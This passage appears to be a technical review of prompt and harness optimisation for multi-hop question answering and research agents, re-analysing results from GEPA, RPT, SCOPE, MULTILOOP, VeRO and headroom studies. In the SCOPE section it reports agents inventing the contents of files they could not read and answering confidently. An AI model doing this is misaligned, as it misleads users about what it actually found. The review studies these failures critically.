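Zhao and colleagues ran Qwen3 8B without its written reasoning, which could explain that model's lower scores but not GPT-4.1 Mini's. Their search set-up may also have differed from the original. GPT-4.1 Mini's HoVer score, 46.2, is almost exactly what Agrawal and colleagues measured before optimisation, so GEPA may do nothing for this model's retrieval.

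The last column shows the same split as the original results. With GPT-4.1 Mini, rewrites helped on HotpotQA and had almost no effect on HoVer. With Qwen3 8B, on average, they helped on HoVer and slightly hurt on HotpotQA. A weaker model seems to benefit more from instructions about searching. GPT-4.1 Mini already wrote decent queries from a one-line prompt, but needed instructions about the answer.

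### Gains with no search

Some experiments give the model the relevant passages with the question, so an optimiser can't raise the score by improving retrieval. Any gain has to come from how the model reads the passages or words its answer.

*Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues, 2026) presents RPT, an optimiser that revises a prompt over several rounds. In each round, RPT runs the current prompt on all 300 training questions, and a critic model writes up to three diagnoses of each wrong answer. RPT groups the diagnoses into ten topics, drops the small ones and compiles the rest into a report. It then uses this report and all the earlier ones to revise the prompt. RPT uses a separate set of 300 questions to choose which version to keep.

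The experiment compared RPT with GEPA, MIPROv2 and Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), a method that collects lessons in a playbook and inserts it into a fixed prompt. GPT-4.1 answered the questions and GPT-5 did the optimising. The scores are for 500 test questions.

| Optimiser | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 55.4 | 66.6 | +11.2 |
| GEPA | 46.6 | 64.4 | +17.8 |
| MIPROv2 | 48.8 | 66.8 | +18.0 |
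| RPT | 55.5 | 68.4 | +12.9 |

All four methods gained 11 to 18 points, although the task had no search step to improve. They started from different prompts in different software, which alone changed the same model's starting score by almost 9 points. Their final scores were within 4 points of each other. With 500 questions, the standard error of each score is about 2 points, so the final ranking means little.

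RPT's final prompt shows where the points came from. The model must copy the shortest passage that answers the question, word for word. If the context has "about 100", the answer is "100". If it has a full date and the question asks for a year, the answer is the four digits. Other rules cover when to keep "City of" or "University of" in a name. A human reader wouldn't care about most of these differences, and "about 100" may even be the better answer, but exact match rewards matching the crowd worker's wording.

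Other parts of the prompt concern the chain of facts. The model has to find the bridge entity, find the passage that links it to the requested attribute, and return that attribute instead of an intermediate result. On the Hield question, it should answer "Sacramento Kings", not "Buddy Hield". The model must also check the direction of a relation, since a company that bought another is easily confused with the one it bought. These rules improve the reasoning in ways that would benefit a real user.

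Exact match has similar effects outside question answering. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes a GEPA run with a DeepSeek model on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, in which exact match rose from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt limited the output to the final boxed answer and fixed conventions such as exact values instead of decimals, which turned near-misses into matches. The average output also fell from 1,104 tokens to 727, which made the system faster.

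### The "minimum phrase" rule

Li and colleagues, whose ReASearch optimiser is itself an agent, looked at wrong answers more closely. Their HotpotQA task also supplies the passages. Before it changed the prompt, the agent wrote a script to sort 126 failures by GPT-4.1 Mini into overlapping groups:

- 68 had faulty reasoning.
- 57 were too wordy. One answer was "No, only Terence Fisher was a British film director" where the reference was "no".
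- 8 were yes-or-no answers with an explanation attached.

The agent then told the model to answer with the minimum phrase, and accuracy rose to 66.0%. Li and colleagues call wordiness the dominant failure, although the group of reasoning failures was larger. Wordiness was probably the easiest to fix.

The rule fixed fewer errors than expected from the count. The seed prompt scored 63.0% on the test set, so it failed on 37% of questions. If length were the only problem in 57 of every 126 failures, a perfect rule would add about 17 points, but the whole search added 4.6. Some of the wordy answers must also have been wrong, or the model must have stayed wordy, or the shorter answers must have introduced new errors. The score was also noisy. When the agent validated its best prompt a second time, the prompt scored 4.2 points lower, a larger change than the rise to 66.0%.

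Rules about form can also conflict. In the agent's notes, "use full names" clashes with "don't repeat question nouns". Using full names helps when the reference is "King Edward II", but dropping question nouns helps when the question already contains part of the phrase and the reference leaves it out. No single rule works for both kinds of question, because the crowd workers weren't consistent.

The agent did find some entity errors. In one question the model confused a company with its chief executive, so the agent added a rule that a "who" question must be answered with a person, not an organisation. It then went back to that question to check that the model now gave a person's name. Giving the wrong type of answer is a reasoning error, but the rule that fixes it reads much like a format rule, so the two categories aren't as separate as the counts make them look.

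### Which failures persist

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also measured how long each kind of failure persisted as RPT revised the prompt. They used the *average run length*, which is the average number of rounds in a row that a topic appears among the diagnoses. A topic that appears in rounds 2, 3, 4 and 6 has one run of three rounds and one run of one round, so its average is two.

On HotpotQA, the failures with the longest runs were these:

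- picking the wrong stretch of text from the passage
- using a different surface form of the right answer, such as another version of a name
- giving the wrong type of answer, or the right type at the wrong level of detail
- mistakes in multi-hop reasoning

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues conclude that the most persistent failures across their three tasks are deeper reasoning errors, not generic formatting errors. That seems right for their mathematics task, where arithmetic errors and misused definitions lasted longest. But it fits the HotpotQA list poorly, since the first two items and part of the third concern the form of the answer.

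A persistent failure may still respond to prompting. In the same experiments, diagnoses of multi-hop errors, wrong text spans and wrong levels of detail came just before some of the largest gains in the training score. The measure records only whether a topic is present, so a topic that shrank from 60 wrong answers to 20 would still count as fully persistent if it remained large enough to appear. Common failures will therefore look persistent even while the optimiser is fixing them. The analysis covers only the searches with GPT-5 as optimiser, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues describe the links between edits and gains as associations, not causes.

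The edits give better evidence of what the optimiser was learning. Almost every kind of HotpotQA failure led to rules about short spans, standard forms of names and level of detail. Multi-hop failures led more often than others to edits about relations and how to read the question. The optimiser therefore responded specifically to reasoning errors, but it kept adding rules about the answer's form. Most of the improvement came early, and the score then stayed fairly level while the prompt continued to grow.

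### Entity tracking in a pool of agents

*EvolveRouter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) optimises the prompts of 24 agents, made by combining four models with six styles of prompting. Each question comes with its passages, and a small trained network, the router, chooses which agents to consult. A rewriting model revises the prompts of agents that do badly but that the router still relies on, and the system keeps a rewrite only if it passes a validation check.

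The accepted rewrites fell into a few recurring types. Some made the agent list and track the entities in the passages, which addresses the problem of confusing one person or company with another. Others turned vague advice into numbered steps, added format rules, or made the agent give its best guess instead of declining to answer. Only the entity rewrites, and perhaps the numbered steps, have much to do with following a chain of facts.

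The gains from these rewrites were small on the multi-hop datasets. Exact match on HotpotQA rose from 56.3% to 58.3%, and on 2WikiMultiHopQA it stayed at 67.7%. On TriviaQA, a trivia dataset not designed to require several hops, it rose from 51.3% to 58.7%. Each test set has only 100 questions, so the HotpotQA gain is two questions, averaged over three runs.

Huang and colleagues also tested the prompts rewritten for HotpotQA, and the router trained on it, on other datasets. F1 rose over the original prompts by 1.2 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 4.8 on questions about news articles and 6.7 on questions about nutrition. 2WikiMultiHopQA, the other multi-hop dataset, gained the least, though it should have gained the most if the rewrites had mainly taught agents to connect facts. General habits such as answering in the right format would explain the pattern better, though a poorly matched router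 may also have hidden some of the benefit.

In the AgentGrad experiments, by contrast, prompts optimised on HotpotQA roughly doubled the seed prompts' score on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Those pipelines ran their own searches, and under AgentGrad's new prompt the summariser had to name the next article to find. Lessons about search may therefore transfer between multi-hop datasets when the pipeline has a search step to improve, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the search prompts from that of the answer prompts, so it can't confirm this.

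### Having a decomposition step and improving it

Systems that split a question into parts do much better than systems that search once. *PRISMA* (2026) describes a multi-agent system in which a planner breaks the question into sub-questions that depend on one another, and a solver writes the answer from the evidence. On MuSiQue, a dataset of questions with two to four hops, the full system answered 30.6% of questions exactly right. Removing the planner cut this to 15.8%, the largest drop from removing any component. A simpler baseline that searched once scored 14.7% on two-hop questions, 0.7% on three-hop and 2.2% on four-hop. Scores this low on the longer questions are expected if a system must get every hop right and misses most of them.

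*STRIDE* (2026) reports a similar result for another system with a planner. Removing the planner lowered exact match on 2WikiMultiHopQA by 19.7 points with Qwen3 8B.

These drops overstate the value of planning, at least for PRISMA, because the version without a planner also made only one query, so part of the loss comes from searching less. The drops also measure the effect of having a planner, while a prompt optimiser keeps the structure fixed and tries to improve each part.

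PRISMA includes a test that is closer to optimisation, in which each trained agent is replaced in turn with its untrained base model. Replacing the solver lowered the score by 6.6 points, more than replacing any other agent, including the planner. Replacing all the agents lowered it by 10.6 points. So although the planner was the most valuable component to have, training helped most in the solver, which writes the answers. A base model may already split questions well enough, just as GPT-4.1 Mini may already write good queries.

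In the same ablation, *STRIDE* did worse than the full system whenever one module was left untrained. Both systems change weights, and training can teach a model things that a prompt can't, so the ranking of modules might be different for prompts.

Retrieval can also fail for reasons unrelated to the query. *Dissecting Agentic RAG* (2026) tests the parts of a search system on 5,000 HotpotQA questions, using a local 7-billion-parameter model. One version used a rule to choose between keyword search and semantic search. The rule checked for names, dates and numbers, and nearly every HotpotQA sub-question contains one, so it almost always made the same choice. Using both kinds of search on every query worked better. A prompt optimiser that could edit only the query writer could not make that change.

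A second round of search did matter in those tests. In one example, the first round ended with "insufficient information" and the second found the answer. Two rounds were enough for most questions, as expected for a dataset of two-hop questions.

### Separating the two effects

Few prompt-optimisation experiments change one module's prompt at a time or report retrieval success separately from answer accuracy. The best substitutes are HoVer, which scores only retrieval, and the HotpotQA versions that supply the passages. Results on both suggest that with GPT-4.1 Mini most of the HotpotQA gain comes from the form of the answer, and the HoVer results suggest that optimised prompts also improve Qwen3 8B's searches. But these results come from different tasks, so they don't separate the effects on retrieval and answering within a single pipeline.

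GEPA's published prompts would make a direct test cheap. The first summariser and the query writer serve the search, and the last module serves the answer, which gives four combinations of seed and optimised prompts:

| | Seed answer prompt | Optimised answer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Seed search prompts | 38.00 | not reported |
| Optimised search prompts | not reported | 69.00 |

Filling the two empty cells would take 600 runs on the 300 test questions, compared with the 6,871 that GEPA used to find the prompts. If the top right cell came out near 65, as the FAPO result suggests, better queries would add only a few points on this benchmark. In the bottom left cell, the seed answer prompt would hide some of the benefit of better searches, because a wordy answer scores 0 even when the searches have found the evidence. Measuring recall (the share of needed articles that the search finds) would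 avoid that problem. The same runs would give recall for each hop, because Agrawal and colleagues' feedback function already lists the missing articles after each search.

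## Trajectory control: when to search, delegate and stop

The standard HotpotQA pipeline always runs two searches. An optimiser can improve the second query, but no prompt can make the pipeline run a third search or skip the second. An agent that chooses its own steps has no fixed number of searches. On the Buddy Hield question, good decomposition means searching for Hield once his name has turned up. Trajectory control covers the agent's other decisions: whether to search again or answer now, what to do when a page won't load, whether to check the team in another source, whether to hand part of the question to another agent, and when to stop.

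The prompt applies at every step, so the effect of one instruction can add up. Suppose an instruction to double-check every fact turns a 10-step run into a 20-step run. If the harness ends all runs at 15 steps, the agent never finishes its checks, though it may already have found the right answer.

### Loops, rigid searches and early exits

Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, analysed over 1.5 million lines of logs from agents working on GAIA and DeepSearch, two benchmarks whose questions take several searches and tools. A planning agent passed work to three others, which searched the web, analysed material and operated a browser. The logs often contained the information the agent needed to recover, but the agent didn't use it. The failures included these:

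- The agent repeated a call that had just failed. In 70 cases it used the wrong name for a tool, although the error message listed the valid names. In 29 it supplied a parameter that the tool doesn't have. More than 180 times it used up its retries on a blocked website without trying an archived copy or another site.
- It stuck to one search term. An agent looking for baseball statistics searched for "walks" and missed the pages that use "base on balls".
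- It kept checking. Plans regularly included a cross-check with another source, even for simple facts from an authoritative one.
- It gave up on the evidence and answered anyway. When it couldn't read a file, the agent sometimes invented the contents and wrote a confident answer from them.

Pei and colleagues don't give the total number of tool calls, so these counts show what goes wrong but not at what rate. The agents also reached their step limit 310 times. Pei and colleagues raised the limit by 50% to test whether the agents needed more steps. The score on GAIA rose only from 32.73% to 33.13%, the score on DeepSearch didn't change, and the agents still reached the limit 250 times on GAIA, down from 255. Most of the extra steps evidently went into the same loops.

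### SCOPE: new rules during the run

GEPA and similar optimisers finish their search before anyone uses the agent, and the prompt then stays fixed. SCOPE changes the prompt while the agent is working:

1. After an error, or after a sub-task that succeeded, a language model reads the recent trace and writes two candidate rules of one to three lines. Another call picks the better one.
2. A classifier judges whether the rule is general or applies only to the current task. General rules stay in the prompt for later tasks if the classifier's confidence is at least 0.85. The others last until the task ends.
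3. The code adds the rule to the prompt of the agent that needs it, in time for one of its next steps.
4. When an agent has more than ten general rules of one kind, a model merges similar rules, removes redundant ones and resolves contradictions.

An error message thus becomes a lasting rule. If a program crashes because of an undefined variable, for example, the new rule might be to define all variables in each piece of code. But on GAIA, 61% of the rules came from steps without an error, such as one to try several variants of a search term.

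SCOPE also runs two versions of this process side by side, one to produce rules that save time and the other to produce rules that make the agent thorough. When a website blocked the browser agent, the efficient version learned to pass the job to the web search agent straight away, while the thorough version learned to look for an archived copy.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, and ACE is the playbook method from the previous section.

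| Benchmark | Fixed prompts | ACE | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 14.23 | 23.72 | 38.64 |
| GAIA | 32.73 | 38.18 | 56.97 |
| DeepSearch | 14.00 | 23.00 | 32.00 |

Every method had two attempts at each task, and a task counted as solved if either attempt was right. SCOPE used one attempt for each of its two versions, which together solved about 57% of GAIA tasks. The efficient version alone solved 44.85% and the thorough version 46.06%, so a user who gets one answer should expect about 45%. That is still at least 12 points above the fixed prompts, which reached 32.73% with two attempts. The other 11 points of SCOPE's combined score come from running two differently instructed agents and counting whichever answer is right.

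SCOPE needs no answer key, so a company can use it without scored examples, but it also has no test of whether a new rule improves the results. It relies instead on the classifier's confidence, and the outcome depends heavily on the confidence threshold. SCOPE solved 47.87% of GAIA with a threshold of 0.50 and 46.66% with 0.95. The chosen value of 0.85 had the highest score on GAIA, so if Pei and colleagues picked it for that reason, the GAIA result is somewhat too high.

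Pei and colleagues also compared places to put the rules. Rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation, gave the best score, 46.06% for a single version. Rules in the user's message gave 41.21%, although the agents made fewer errors (1,000 against 1,461) and hit the step limit less often (130 times against 227). Pei and colleagues think the agents treated rules in the user's message as direct orders and ended runs too early. The difference in score is only 8 of 165 tasks and could be chance. Still, the comparison shows that a shorter run with fewer errors isn't necessarily better, and an optimiser that rewarded low error counts would have chosen the lower-scoring placement.

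The SCOPE paper's claim that the method cut step-limit hits by 45%, from 255 to 139, looks too strong. In the paper's placement comparison, 139 is the figure for a mixed placement that the final method doesn't use. The system-prompt placement it does use had 227 hits, a fall of only 11%. SCOPE's gains on GAIA therefore probably come less from stopping on time than from better choices along the way.

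Stronger models have some of the same problems. With GPT-5.4, the GAIA score rose from 49.80% to 67.30%, and errors fell from 1,083 to 473.

### BabyAI: one rule about when to drop

An agent that adopts rules without testing them can also abandon a good prompt. Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents*, observed this in BabyAI, a set of text-based games in which an agent moves around a grid and handles objects. The agent fails a game if it hasn't finished within 64 steps. The task model was GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI.

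The agent has two parts, each with its own prompt. A descriptor summarises what is visible, and an action selector reads the summary, updates a short plan and picks one action. In each of 20 rounds, an analyser model reads six games, decides which prompt was at fault and suggests a change, and another model edits the prompt. The optimiser keeps the change only if the average result improves by a set margin, first on that round's games and then on a fixed set of 20.

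The hardest task, PutNext, is to pick up one object and put it down next to another. A single agent without the split scored 0% under every starting prompt. The split agent scored 8.3% before optimisation and 72.5% after it, so the widely quoted rise from 0% to 72.5% compares two different agents. Optimisation added 64 percentage points to the split agent's score, but only when the search started from a detailed hand-written prompt. From a plain prompt, the split agent never got above 13.3%, and the optimised single agent stayed near zero.

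Fernandes and colleagues trace the jump to a single added passage. The original prompt required the agent to face the target directly "in all cases". This works for picking things up, but the drop action puts the object on the square directly in front of the agent, so an agent next to the target and facing it has no free square to drop on. The new passage requires the agent to stop two squares away, facing the target, and drop the object in between.

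The optimiser received a description of the game's physics that the playing agent never saw, so part of what it did was pass on a fact. But that fact governs the timing of a step, and only failed PutNext games could show that it mattered. Prompts optimised on the other four tasks never raised PutNext above 15%.

The passage probably took shape over several rounds. Fernandes and colleagues describe it as the only change that the optimiser accepted in that search, but they also count four accepted changes, and the score on the fixed games was already 60% before the last one.

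In another search, the optimiser accepted every change without testing it. It found much the same rule and reached 70.0%, then went on editing. By the end, one sentence required the agent to drop only while facing the target, another required it to turn away before dropping, and the score had fallen to 8.3%. The analyser's history marked every earlier change as accepted, so nothing in it showed that anything had gone wrong. SCOPE's merging step is meant to catch such contradictions, but it catches only those that a model detects by reading the rules.

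A strict test didn't help either. When a change had to help across all 20 games of the round, final PutNext scores ranged from 8.3% to 49.2%, depending on how large the gain had to be. When it had to help only on the six games that had prompted it, before the same final check, scores ranged from 63.3% to 77.5%. At the start the agent wins about one game in 20, so a useful change can easily show no gain in a batch. Each figure comes from one search, and some of the spread must be luck.

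The best setting raised the average across all five BabyAI tasks from 65.5% to 79.2%, but 94% of the increase came from one task, PutNext.

### MULTILOOP: an orchestrator and its subagents

In a multi-agent system, trajectory control includes delegation. An *orchestrator* splits the question and starts *subagents*, each of which runs its own searches and returns only its answer. The orchestrator must decide how many subagents to start, what to ask each one, and whether a sub-question must wait for the answer to another.

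*MULTILOOP* (Gottesman, Yona and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an optimiser can improve these decisions. It used DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark of 900 research questions whose answers are often lists. An answer counts only if it has every correct item and no wrong ones. Gemini 3 Flash answered the questions, and the optimiser was a coding agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each of ten rounds, the agent read the traces of the latest runs and edited the harness.

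It trained on ten questions, chosen because none of the unoptimised systems could solve them. The other 890 were the test set, and each system attempted them twice. In one experiment the optimiser could change any part of the multi-agent harness, and in another it could edit only the prompts, including tool descriptions and the messages that the harness inserts during a run. The table shows the percentage of fully correct answers, with 95% confidence intervals.

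| System | Before | Prompts only | Whole harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 68.69 ± 2.16 | not tested | 65.54 ± 2.21 |
| Orchestrator with subagents | 67.27 ± 2.18 | 64.62 ± 2.22 | 71.88 ± 2.09 |

The multi-agent system gained 4.61 points when the optimiser could edit everything and lost 2.65 when it could edit only prompts. The single agent lost 3.15 points when the optimiser could edit its whole harness, because the optimiser cut all tool results to 30,000 characters. That change suited the ten training questions but not the test set.

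The run statistics suggest why prompt-only editing failed. These are averages per test question for the multi-agent system.

| | Before | Prompts only | Whole harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagents started | 10.9 | 7.7 | 14.0 |
| Steps per subagent | 13.9 | 20.6 | 17.9 |
| Total subagent steps | 152 | 158 | 250 |
| Subagents that hit the 30-step limit | 19% | 46% | 35% |
| Cost | $4.25 | $5.25 | $7.15 |

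After prompt-only editing, the system did about as much work as before but used fewer subagents, each of which ran for longer. Nearly half of them hit the 30-step limit, at which point the orchestrator loses anything a subagent has found but not reported. Gottesman and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, with the optimiser pushing individual subagents into longer, less effective runs instead of improving delegation. That seems plausible, since optimising on ten very hard questions would favour persistence.

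Hitting the limit also became more common after whole-harness editing, which raised the score, so it can't be the whole explanation. The number of subagents that finished may matter more. Multiplying the figures in the table gives about 9 finished subagents per question before optimisation, 9 after whole-harness editing and 4 after prompt-only editing.

The optimised multi-agent system's 3.19-point lead over the best single agent is uncertain, because the system's interval overlaps with that of the unoptimised single agent. The intervals before and after prompt-only editing also overlap, so this editing may have done no harm. The 7.26-point gap between prompt-only and whole-harness editing is much more certain.

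Even so, the intervals are probably too narrow. The usual formula gives a half-width of 2.18 points for 1,780 independent answers, but these answers came from only 890 questions, and two answers to the same question tend to agree. The intervals also leave out differences between searches. Gottesman and colleagues report one search per setting, and repeated GEPA searches on HotpotQA differed by several points.

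The best system also took about 64% more subagent steps than the original, so some of its gain may come from the extra work rather than a better design. Gottesman and colleagues leave a comparison at equal compute to later work. They used only ten training questions, but more would have been expensive, since one pass over the ten cost $104 with the original harness and $213 with the optimised one.

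### Failures that optimisation repaired

Gottesman and colleagues read 11 multi-agent runs closely, drew up seven kinds of failure, and counted how many of the ten training questions showed each kind before and after whole-harness editing. Five of the seven account for most of the result:

| Failure | Typical case | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the final answer | A long explanation where the question wants a list | Largely repaired |
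| Retrieval scope | The agent loses track of a condition in the question | Largely repaired |
| Links between sources | Subagents find the right facts, but nobody joins them | Largely repaired |
| Orchestration | The orchestrator starts dependent sub-questions at the same time | Persisted |
| Tool use | An agent uses Python only to run more web searches | Persisted |

Most of the repairs were easy. The optimiser added an instruction to output only the requested answer, much like the rules that GEPA and RPT wrote for HotpotQA, and gave subagents a tool for downloading files. Gottesman and colleagues attribute the final increase to 71.88% to stricter answer formatting and refinements to that tool. The tool was the only change to the system's architecture, and the optimiser never altered what subagents send back to the orchestrator.

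One of their examples is a multi-hop question that asks for the part number of an oil-filter cap on the most expensive 2020 Toyota SUV whose battery has the same chemistry as the 2021 Toyota Aqua's. Before optimisation, the orchestrator guessed at several vehicles and looked up all their part numbers at once. Afterwards, it first looked up the Aqua's battery, then which SUVs used the same chemistry, and only then the part.

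Trajectory control should produce this behaviour, but the new instructions don't explain it well. Under the ones that Gottesman and colleagues reproduce, the orchestrator should split a question into independent parts and research them in parallel. That suits a comparison of five countries but is bad advice when each fact depends on the one before. Among the 11 runs, 9 questions went from fully wrong to fully right. Better ordering of dependent sub-questions accounted for 3 of these, and the download tool for the other 6. In the two runs that went from right to wrong, the orchestrator got stuck in long rounds of verification.

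Orchestration failures persisted, but delegation could have improved without the failure count showing it. A question counts as an orchestration failure if it has at least one such mistake, so a run with one bad delegation counts the same as a run with eight. These were also the hardest questions in the benchmark, and an agent that runs for longer has more chances to make a mistake.

### Why optimisers mostly edit prompts

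Other optimisers that are free to change any part of an agent also tend to make surface edits. In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) let coding agents improve simple agents that ran on GPT-4.1 Mini, and had a model label every change. After the first round, the optimisers attempted prompt changes more than half the time on every task. The variety of changes also dropped sharply after that round. Ursekar and colleagues attribute this drop to optimisers returning to prompts when more ambitious changes failed.

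They also compared what the optimiser was allowed to edit. All the optimisers in the table used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and scores run from 0 to 1. GAIA, TAU-Bench Retail (customer service for a shop) and SimpleQA (factual questions) involve tools. The average also includes mathematics and science questions, on which no optimiser gained much.

| What the optimiser could edit | GAIA | Retail | SimpleQA | Average of five |
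|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting agent) | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Prompts, tool descriptions, settings | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| The same, using GEPA | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Whole harness | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

Whole-harness editing did best on all three tool-using tasks. On GAIA the starting agent had no tools, and an optimiser limited to prompts couldn't give it any. GEPA still got most of the way to the whole-harness score, so the choice of optimiser explains part of the gap. The GAIA scores are probably too high for every method, because the same questions seem to have been used both to choose which version to keep and to score it.

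Claude Code used the same model and could edit more than prompts, but it lacked VeRO's tools for viewing traces and running controlled evaluations. It averaged 0.53, slightly below the optimisers that could edit only prompts.

Structural changes can also make runs longer without making them better. In one of the VeRO searches, the optimiser gave a simple agent a multi-step tool for verifying answers. The agent's GAIA score rose by 5.75 points, but its score fell by 17.8 points on SimpleQA, where one lookup is usually enough. In a separate test on Terminal-Bench, two of three searches fixed a bug that had caused 11 of the original agent's 41 crashes. The agent from one of these searches still solved 27 of 89 tasks, the same number as the original, because other changes broke tasks that had worked. The third search never fixed the bug, but its agent solved the most tasks, 33.

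Prompts are therefore a safer target for an optimiser than code, because a bad sentence rarely breaks a system and a bad code change often does. A larger search space can also use up the budget. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) reports that when a reflective optimiser worked on four parts of a harness separately, the gains added up to 0.164, but optimising all four together gained only 0.015. Almost all the value lay in one part, and dividing the budget left too little for it.

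*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) adds that an optimiser without a log of its earlier edits and their results tends to rediscover similar fixes. FAPO narrows the search by trying prompt changes before structural ones.

Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, push the search towards structure more directly. Their optimiser keeps a record of every edit and its effect. When progress stalls, it reserves part of each round for parts of the harness that it hasn't yet touched. They also limit the length of runs, by accepting a change that clearly raises the score only if

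ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ΔS,

where ΔS is the gain in score, ΔC is the relative increase in tokens per run, and β₀ and β₁ are constants. A change that makes the agent check everything twice would have to earn a gain large enough to pay for the extra steps.

The limit on run length matters because optimising only for the score tends to lengthen runs. On office and legal tasks, the starting harness used 1.56 million tokens per run. The optimised harness used 3.80 million without any of these rules and 2.42 million with them. On three benchmarks not used in optimisation, the average score was 39.7 for the starting harness, 40.3 for the harness optimised without the rules and 43.6 for the one optimised with them. The rules also include a screen for edits that fit only the training tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of limiting run length or of steering the search towards structure.

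## Headroom: when a better prompt has little to add

An optimiser can raise a score only as far as the best possible prompt would take it. That distance is the headroom:

H = s_max − s_now

Here s_now is the system's current score, and s_max is the best score that any prompt could reach with the same model, harness and metric. FAPO's extra searches took GPT-4.1 Mini to 84% on HoVer, but they changed the harness, so we can't infer s_max for the original three-search pipeline from that score.

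Nobody can measure s_max, because that would mean trying every possible prompt. A search can only set a lower bound. If a new prompt gains 10 points on fresh questions, the headroom was at least 10 points, within measurement noise. If a search finds no better prompt, there may be no headroom, or the search may have missed it. The exception is a perfect score, which leaves no headroom. In *Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, 2026), the reasoning model qwen3.8-flash solved all 60 AIME problems it was tested on.

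On HoVer, the GEPA searches with GPT-4.1 Mini had gained about 5 points at most, which suggested that this model had little left to gain. In *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA with Qwen3 8B as the task model and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5 as the reflection model, then gave the resulting prompts to GPT-4.1 Mini unchanged. Its score rose from 42.7% to 58.0%, so the headroom was at least 15 points, and the earlier searches had missed most of it.

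### Six optimisers on four tasks

The "coin flip" study by Zhang and colleagues is the most direct test of how often prompt optimisation helps at all. They compared APE, OPRO, EvoPrompt, PromptBreeder, a method that adds worked examples from successful runs, and PROSE, their own evolutionary optimiser. Each method tried about 100 candidate prompts on 20 training questions and was then tested on 100 new ones. They ran each of the six methods three times on each of four tasks, for 72 searches per model.

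The table gives the number of methods whose average test score beat the unoptimised prompt, and the gain of the best one.

| Task | Haiku 4.5, unoptimised | Methods ahead | Best gain | Nova Lite, unoptimised | Methods ahead | Best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback-Bench | 82.4 | 1 of 6 | +1.1 | 80.4 | 4 of 6 | +1.5 |
| HelpSteer2 | 68.0 | 6 of 6 | +6.8 | 70.7 | 1 of 6 | +2.1 |
| WildBench | 68.9 | 2 of 6 | +0.7 | 64.6 | 1 of 6 | +1.0 |
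| XSum | 76.0 | 2 of 6 | +0.6 | 73.5 | 1 of 6 | +0.4 |

With Claude Haiku 4.5, 49% of the 72 searches ended below the unoptimised prompt, but results differed by task. On HelpSteer2 all six methods gained, by 4.8 points on average, while the average change on the other three tasks was slightly negative. If none of the 18 HelpSteer2 searches ended below the unoptimised prompt, then 35 of the other 54 did, or 65%. The paper's conclusion attaches the 49% to those three tasks alone, but the 72 searches include HelpSteer2. The failure rate would have been near zero with four tasks like HelpSteer2 and around two thirds with four like XSum. The 49% therefore mostly reflects which four tasks the researchers picked, and isn't the probability that optimisation will fail on a new task.

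HelpSteer2 differed from the other three tasks in its output format. The model has to rate a response against a rubric and return the ratings as JSON. Haiku can do this when the prompt asks for it but writes prose by default, a pattern Zhang and colleagues call "can but doesn't". All the methods that reached about 74 independently found the same structure. The other three tasks accept free-form text, and Haiku already writes that about as well as it would with any of these prompts.

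The study is limited as evidence about multi-hop work because its six methods didn't include GEPA and its tasks involve a single agent with no search step. These tasks therefore have no second query to improve.

### A pre-test with 20 questions

Zhang and colleagues propose checking for headroom before running a full search. The test is to write 10 to 20 candidate prompts and score them alongside the unoptimised prompt on 20 held-out questions. They recommend a full search only if the best candidate gains more than 2 points, and otherwise keeping the prompt and spending the effort elsewhere. They estimate that the test takes ten minutes and costs about $5, and they report that it perfectly separated HelpSteer2 from the other three tasks in their data.

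The idea is sensible, but 20 questions are too few. The standard error of an average gain is σ/√n, where n is the number of questions and σ is the standard deviation of the gain across questions. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, a study by Andrea Giummarra and colleagues, measured σ in four searches on HotpotQA and MATH-500 and got 18 to 32 points. With 20 questions, the standard error is 4 to 7 points, at least twice the gain the test is meant to detect. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 330 to 1,040 questions.

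Scores from a graded rubric may vary less than this, but σ would have to be under 4.5 points for 20 questions to be enough. With an all-or-nothing metric such as exact match, the threshold makes no sense, because one question out of 20 is worth 5 points. The test also uses the best of several candidates, so chance inflates the result. With σ at 18, the best of ten prompts that are no better than the original would appear to gain about 6 points. On a multi-hop benchmark, the test would therefore nearly always favour optimising.

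The test could also miss real headroom, because it is a small version of APE. On HelpSteer2, the one task with clear headroom, APE gained only 1.3 points with about 100 candidates, the smallest gain of the six methods. Zhang and colleagues still recommend an APE-style search for tasks that pass the test, because APE didn't overfit.

I would put more weight on their other suggestion.

A person can look for the "can but doesn't" pattern by reading 20 failed outputs, since a wrong format is visible without statistics.

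The current prompt's score can also change. Yang and Li ran the same 931-character prompt through the same service twice, 48 hours apart, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It scored 0.87 the first time and 0.65 the second, and the original behaviour returned in later checks. They attributed the drop to a change on the provider's side. Comparing a new prompt on the first day with the old prompt on the second day would have shown more than 20 points of headroom that didn't exist. Yang and Li therefore run both prompts on the same day in their own comparisons.

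### What a prompt can and can't supply

Headroom depends on why the system is failing. Two papers from late 2026 sort the reasons in different ways. Yang and Li separate missing knowledge, physical limits such as a cap on output length, and what they call protocol errors, where the model gets the format or the instructions wrong. Giummarra and colleagues separate reasoning, the form of the answer, and whether the server returns an answer at all. Together they give five kinds of failure:

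| Why the system fails | Can a prompt fix it? |
|---|---|
| Wrong form of answer | Usually |
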